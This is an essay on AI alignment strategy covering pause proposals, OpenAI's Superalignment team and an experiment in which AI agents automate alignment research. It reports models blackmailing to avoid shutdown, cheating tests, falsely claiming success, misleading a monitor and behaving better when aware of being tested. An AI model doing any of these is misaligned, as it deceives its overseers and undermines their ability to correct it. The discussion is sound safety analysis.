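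Bostrom's result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depends heavily on leaving out future people. If the risk were 95% and research could not reduce it, his simple model would recommend launching at once, and most people would rightly refuse. He shows that the best delay is longer for people who would value an extra year less if they already expected to live for centuries. The mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he called that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom advised readers of the online version not to fixate on the specific numbers, and in a reply to comments he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct.

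Bostrom's more detailed model considers when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of the scenarios he models, it is best to reach that point quickly and then hold the system back for some months or a few years. Amodei makes a similar argument about the value of studying real systems, but he wants to slow down before such a system exists. Bostrom's plan depends on a company that has just won the race being willing to wait and able to keep the system secure in the meantime.

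### Lost benefits and competition

A slowdown would mainly harm people who are old or ill. In Bostrom's model, if the risk from launching AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying each year would want to launch after about four years, while a healthy 20-year-old would wait for decades. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, even a one-year delay would kill a great many people who had no say in it. Opponents can fairly demand that anyone who proposes a slowdown show what safety researchers will do with the time.

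But people can still use existing AI systems if the development of more powerful ones slows. Doctors and biologists could continue to apply existing systems to medicine during a pause. Bostrom also notes that if ordinary research or weaker AI systems led to a way to slow ageing, people could accept a much longer wait for superintelligence.

Competition is a more serious objection, because a slowdown that only careful developers observe can increase the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company leads a careless one by a year, and that launching would carry a 20% risk for the careful company and a 40% risk for the careless one. The careful company could spend eleven months on safety, cut its risk to 15%, and still launch first. If it stops for two years to reach 10%, the careless company launches first and the risk is 40%. The lead therefore limits how long the careful company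 can usefully wait alone. A long halt must include every serious competitor, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

Neither the United States nor China showed much interest in a joint slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump answered Amodei's first essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development. Amodei had given China some reason to think so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that China could not use a slowdown to overtake the United States. The restrictions would lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer pause without a treaty, but they also make a treaty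 harder to get.

Lifland accepts that the American lead is far shorter than the many years he thinks safety requires. He wants the United States to pause development first, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China is determined to race anyway, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing. This plan addresses the competition argument better than an unconditional ban, because the United States would not have to stay paused while a rival built superintelligence. But failed negotiations would use up part of the lead, leaving companies less time for safety than if they had never paused.

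## Using AI systems to do alignment research

If competition limits a slowdown to a year or two, safety researchers will have to get much more done in the time they have. One way is to let AI systems do most of the work. OpenAI adopted this plan on 5 July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

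### OpenAI's four-year plan

In its announcement *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it had no way to control a superintelligence. Its existing methods relied on people to tell good behaviour from bad, which they would not be able to do reliably for systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI thought superintelligence might arrive within the decade. It gave a team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

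The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on vast amounts of computing power. To make the first one trustworthy, the team would use AI systems to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

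OpenAI invited applications from machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, telling them the problem was tractable and they could make enormous contributions. That December, OpenAI and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered outside researchers $10 million in grants.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever had voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and did not return to work after Altman got his job back. Sutskever left the company in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

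In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a *Fortune* article, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that the team never got close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One said that nobody had explained how to calculate the share. OpenAI could have given the team 1% a year for three years and still claimed that the other 17% was coming in the fourth. Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the shortage began, but Leike's public complaint supports their account, and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by promising to keep improving safety work, with more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

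In its best-known experiment, the team trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. The team measured how much of the performance gap between the two models the strong one recovered. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong one gets 90% when trained on correct answers, the gap is 30 points. A strong model that gets 80% after training on the weak model's answers has recovered two thirds of it. The team never got the chips it needed to try more ambitious ideas. We therefore can't learn much from the team's end about whether its plan could have worked, but it is good evidence that a company can call a problem vital, recruit people to solve it and still not give them what they need.

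### Aligning only the next system

In a March 2022 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Leike proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment. He thought people could do without a permanent solution if they built one AI system that did alignment research as well as human experts and was safe enough to use for it. That system could then help align a somewhat more capable successor, which would help align the one after that.

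The plan depends on research being easier to judge than to produce. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Leike said this was true of many tasks, including alignment research. A sudoku solution, for example, takes far less time to check than to find. But a persuasive argument that an AI system is safe may well take longer to check than to write.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave another reason to start by aligning a human-level AI researcher rather than a superintelligence. If people can align a superintelligence unaided, they can also align the human-level researcher and then have its help, and if they can't, they may still be able to align the researcher. So in principle they lose nothing by starting with it. But a system that can do alignment research can probably do capability research too, and its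 owner may prefer to use it for that.

By January 2026 Leike was working at Anthropic, and in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) he wrote that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". A year earlier he had been nervous because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning lied, cheated on coding tests and, in trials, blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. He now thought his fears had been exaggerated.

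His main evidence came from automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into behaving badly and a third scores the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than Anthropic's models from May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Simple remedies had worked. A modest amount of extra training material almost eliminated harmful behaviour by models working as agents. The models might have behaved well only because they recognised the tests, so Anthropic looked inside them for signs of this. When it removed some training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, the model behaved better.

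Leike also thought an automated researcher was close. Claude already wrote almost all of his team's research code and did most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

Leike works for the company whose models he was praising, but he acknowledged gaps. He said alignment was still "on easy mode" because people could understand what the models of 2026 did, and that his team had made little progress on tasks that are hard to judge. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by a colleague of his, makes a similar distinction and describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". Leike had also rated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as highly as Opus 4.5. Six months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so good audit results for one generation of models are a weak guarantee for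 the next.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, because the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, alignment is hard but highly tractable, and encouraging results are a reason to spend more on it.

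### Ten failures, five automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a direct test of the idea on ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure. Chen and Kirchner were at Anthropic, and Wen was at Berkeley.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
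| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request that somebody has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
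| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked a small open model that showed it clearly. Four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. It then shared its score with the other four and tried again.

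Chen and colleagues told the automated researchers which tests would count but did not show them the questions. The automated researchers were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on test data, and a separate copy of Claude checked their code for both. Chen and colleagues also kept one test for each failure secret from the automated researchers.

A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so an improvement from 60% to 80% counted as half. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from the three to five tests for each failure using the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. A method therefore had to improve the model on every test to score above zero overall. For example, scores of 90%, 60% and zero have the same ordinary average as three scores of 50%, but their geometric mean is zero instead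 of 50%.

The automated researchers made progress on all ten failures. Their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on all ten hidden tests, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When another AI model tried to provoke the failure in conversation, the chosen methods helped in almost every case. These results are good evidence that the models' behaviour had changed, and that the automated researchers had not merely learned to pass particular tests.

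The models' other abilities declined more than the abstract's phrase "largely preserving general capability" suggests. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions, and rejected a method only if the statistical ranges for the model's scores before and after training did not overlap. With a few hundred questions per test, a method could pass despite a fall of about 11 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single fall was large enough to fail the check, but a fall in all ten cases is very unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the check rules out only a collapse.

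### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal for one of seven failures, which the team carried out. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running five automated researchers for the full 48 hours cost about $960, at $4 an hour each, not counting the chips for training. Eight hours of one human researcher's time cost $1,200.

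The comparison heavily favoured the automated researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, whereas the automated ones made roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure. The geometric mean added to the humans' disadvantage, since a proposal that failed one of the four tests got zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Picking the best of 150 attempts also inflates the top score through luck. If all 150 were equally good and random error typically shifted scores by 3 points, the winner would still appear about 8 points better than it was. A fair comparison would let the human researchers run experiments too.

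The result is still useful evidence about cheap, persistent searching. In another test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 that chose their own direction. But all the runs could draw on human ideas in the published literature, and removing the literature survey from one run on sycophancy lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods were versions of one approach that built on work from 2023. The best human and automated methods against deception used the same basic idea, training the model to answer under pressure as it does without it.

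Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that score, which covers only the ten known failures.

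A monitor found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight cases, the automated researcher tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the cheating produced a winning method. Chen and colleagues warn that these systems were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

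They also warn that an automated researcher has nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. Some failures may also appear only when an AI agent works for days. Five automated researchers can make 150 half-hour attempts in two days, but if each attempt took a week, they would need 30 weeks. Capability research often gets quicker feedback, so alignment research could fall behind even if it kept advancing. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would persist after further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

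### Research that nobody can easily check

Three months before the experiment was published, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) described how automating alignment research could fail even if the AI systems were not plotting against anyone. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute and include Geoffrey Irving, worry that people might launch a dangerous system because a large body of careful-looking research has led them to believe it is safe.

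Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear test of success. Others don't, but people still judge them well, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that have no clear test and that people tend to judge wrongly. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more powerful one. Researchers can't safely find out by giving the powerful model a chance to do serious harm, so they rely on indirect signs such as honesty tests. They must also choose which lines of research to pursue and combine many uncertain results into one estimate of the risk.

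Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues think mistakes by AI systems would be harder to find, partly because developers train the systems to win human approval. This training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI systems would produce far more research to check, and some of the arguments might be beyond human understanding.

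The behavior of current models gives some support to this concern. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases. These errors were easy to catch, but models could behave similarly in alignment research, much of which may also be too hard for them.

Research with no obvious mistakes can also build false confidence if people treat related results as independent evidence. The Alignment Project had already asked researchers to study this problem. Suppose ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong and all ten miss the signs that a model is dangerous. The chance of missing the danger is then at least 5%, and ninety more studies based on the same theory would not bring it below that.

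Copies of one AI model are likely to share assumptions in this way. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked the code and reviewed suspected cheating, while another Claude model ran and scored the conversations. Tests built by other people provided some independent evidence, but a blind spot common to Claude models could have affected several of the checks at once. One reader of Leike's post pointed out that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes. Developers could get some of this benefit by having models from competing companies check each other's work, though those models are trained on much of the same text.

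The danger grows if each generation of AI certifies the next. If every step has a 5% chance of an undetected failure, the chance that ten steps in a row go well is only about 60%. Like MIRI, Bowkis and colleagues fear that people might get no chance to correct a mistake.

Researchers have proposed two ways to train AI systems for work that people are bad at judging. Developers could train them on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the skill carries over to designing new ones. But nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without being able to judge the new tests. Developers could instead break a hard judgement into smaller ones, as in debate. Existing methods do this badly when the pieces of evidence depend on one another, and some of the smaller judgements may still be too difficult.

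Bowkis and colleagues also suggest experiments that could begin now. One team could ask an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. Researchers could also give non-experts AI help with a problem that experts have already solved and see whether the non-experts reach the right answer. Such studies are needed because Bowkis and colleagues argue plausibly that automated errors are harder to find than human ones, but have not measured the difference.

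### When delegation would be safe

Carlsmith is more hopeful about automation, though he agrees that poor judgement of the results could ruin it. He says people have a good record in sciences where experiments or mathematics can settle disputes, but a poor one in philosophy and forecasting, where they mostly have to think and argue. Much alignment research is experimental, and he expects AI systems to do that part first. The systems could then use experiments to improve the methods for judging the rest. For example, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from an AI system, then test whether physicists from other fields can use it to reproduce them.

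One of his conditions for safe delegation is that people can judge the work. They must also prevent AI systems from sabotaging the research or holding back their best work, or have checks strong enough to get good results from systems inclined to do either. He finds the second option frightening and would use it only temporarily. Finally, the work needs enough time, staff and computing power, so he thinks restraint in developing AI is important even if automation succeeds.

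The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that AI systems can reduce one large part of the difficulty. For a few dollars an hour, they can now do much of the work of testing remedies for known, measurable faults, which used to take up scarce researchers' time. The experiment provides little evidence that Carlsmith's first condition can be met where the work is hard to judge, because good tests already existed for all ten failures. The low rate of detected cheating is mildly reassuring about current models, but it is weak evidence about systems able to fool their monitors. The Superalignment team is an example of how easily the last condition can fail.

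How much automation speeds up alignment research depends on how much work remains for people. Leike wrote that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small part of his team's time. If that part is 5% and AI systems do everything else instantly, research can go at most twenty times faster. If people have to spend half their time deciding what the results mean, as they might with systems more capable than themselves, it can go at most twice as fast. The same AI systems would probably also accelerate capability research, so any gain in alignment research has to be compared with the gain there.

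Carlsmith worries that talk of handing the problem to AI will make people complacent, or give companies an excuse to press ahead with dangerous systems. A funder might also see no point in paying human researchers for work that machines will soon do more cheaply. On present evidence, that would be a mistake. The automated researchers could work on deception and jailbreaks because people had already identified those failures and built ways to measure them, and somebody still has to do the same for failures that have no test.
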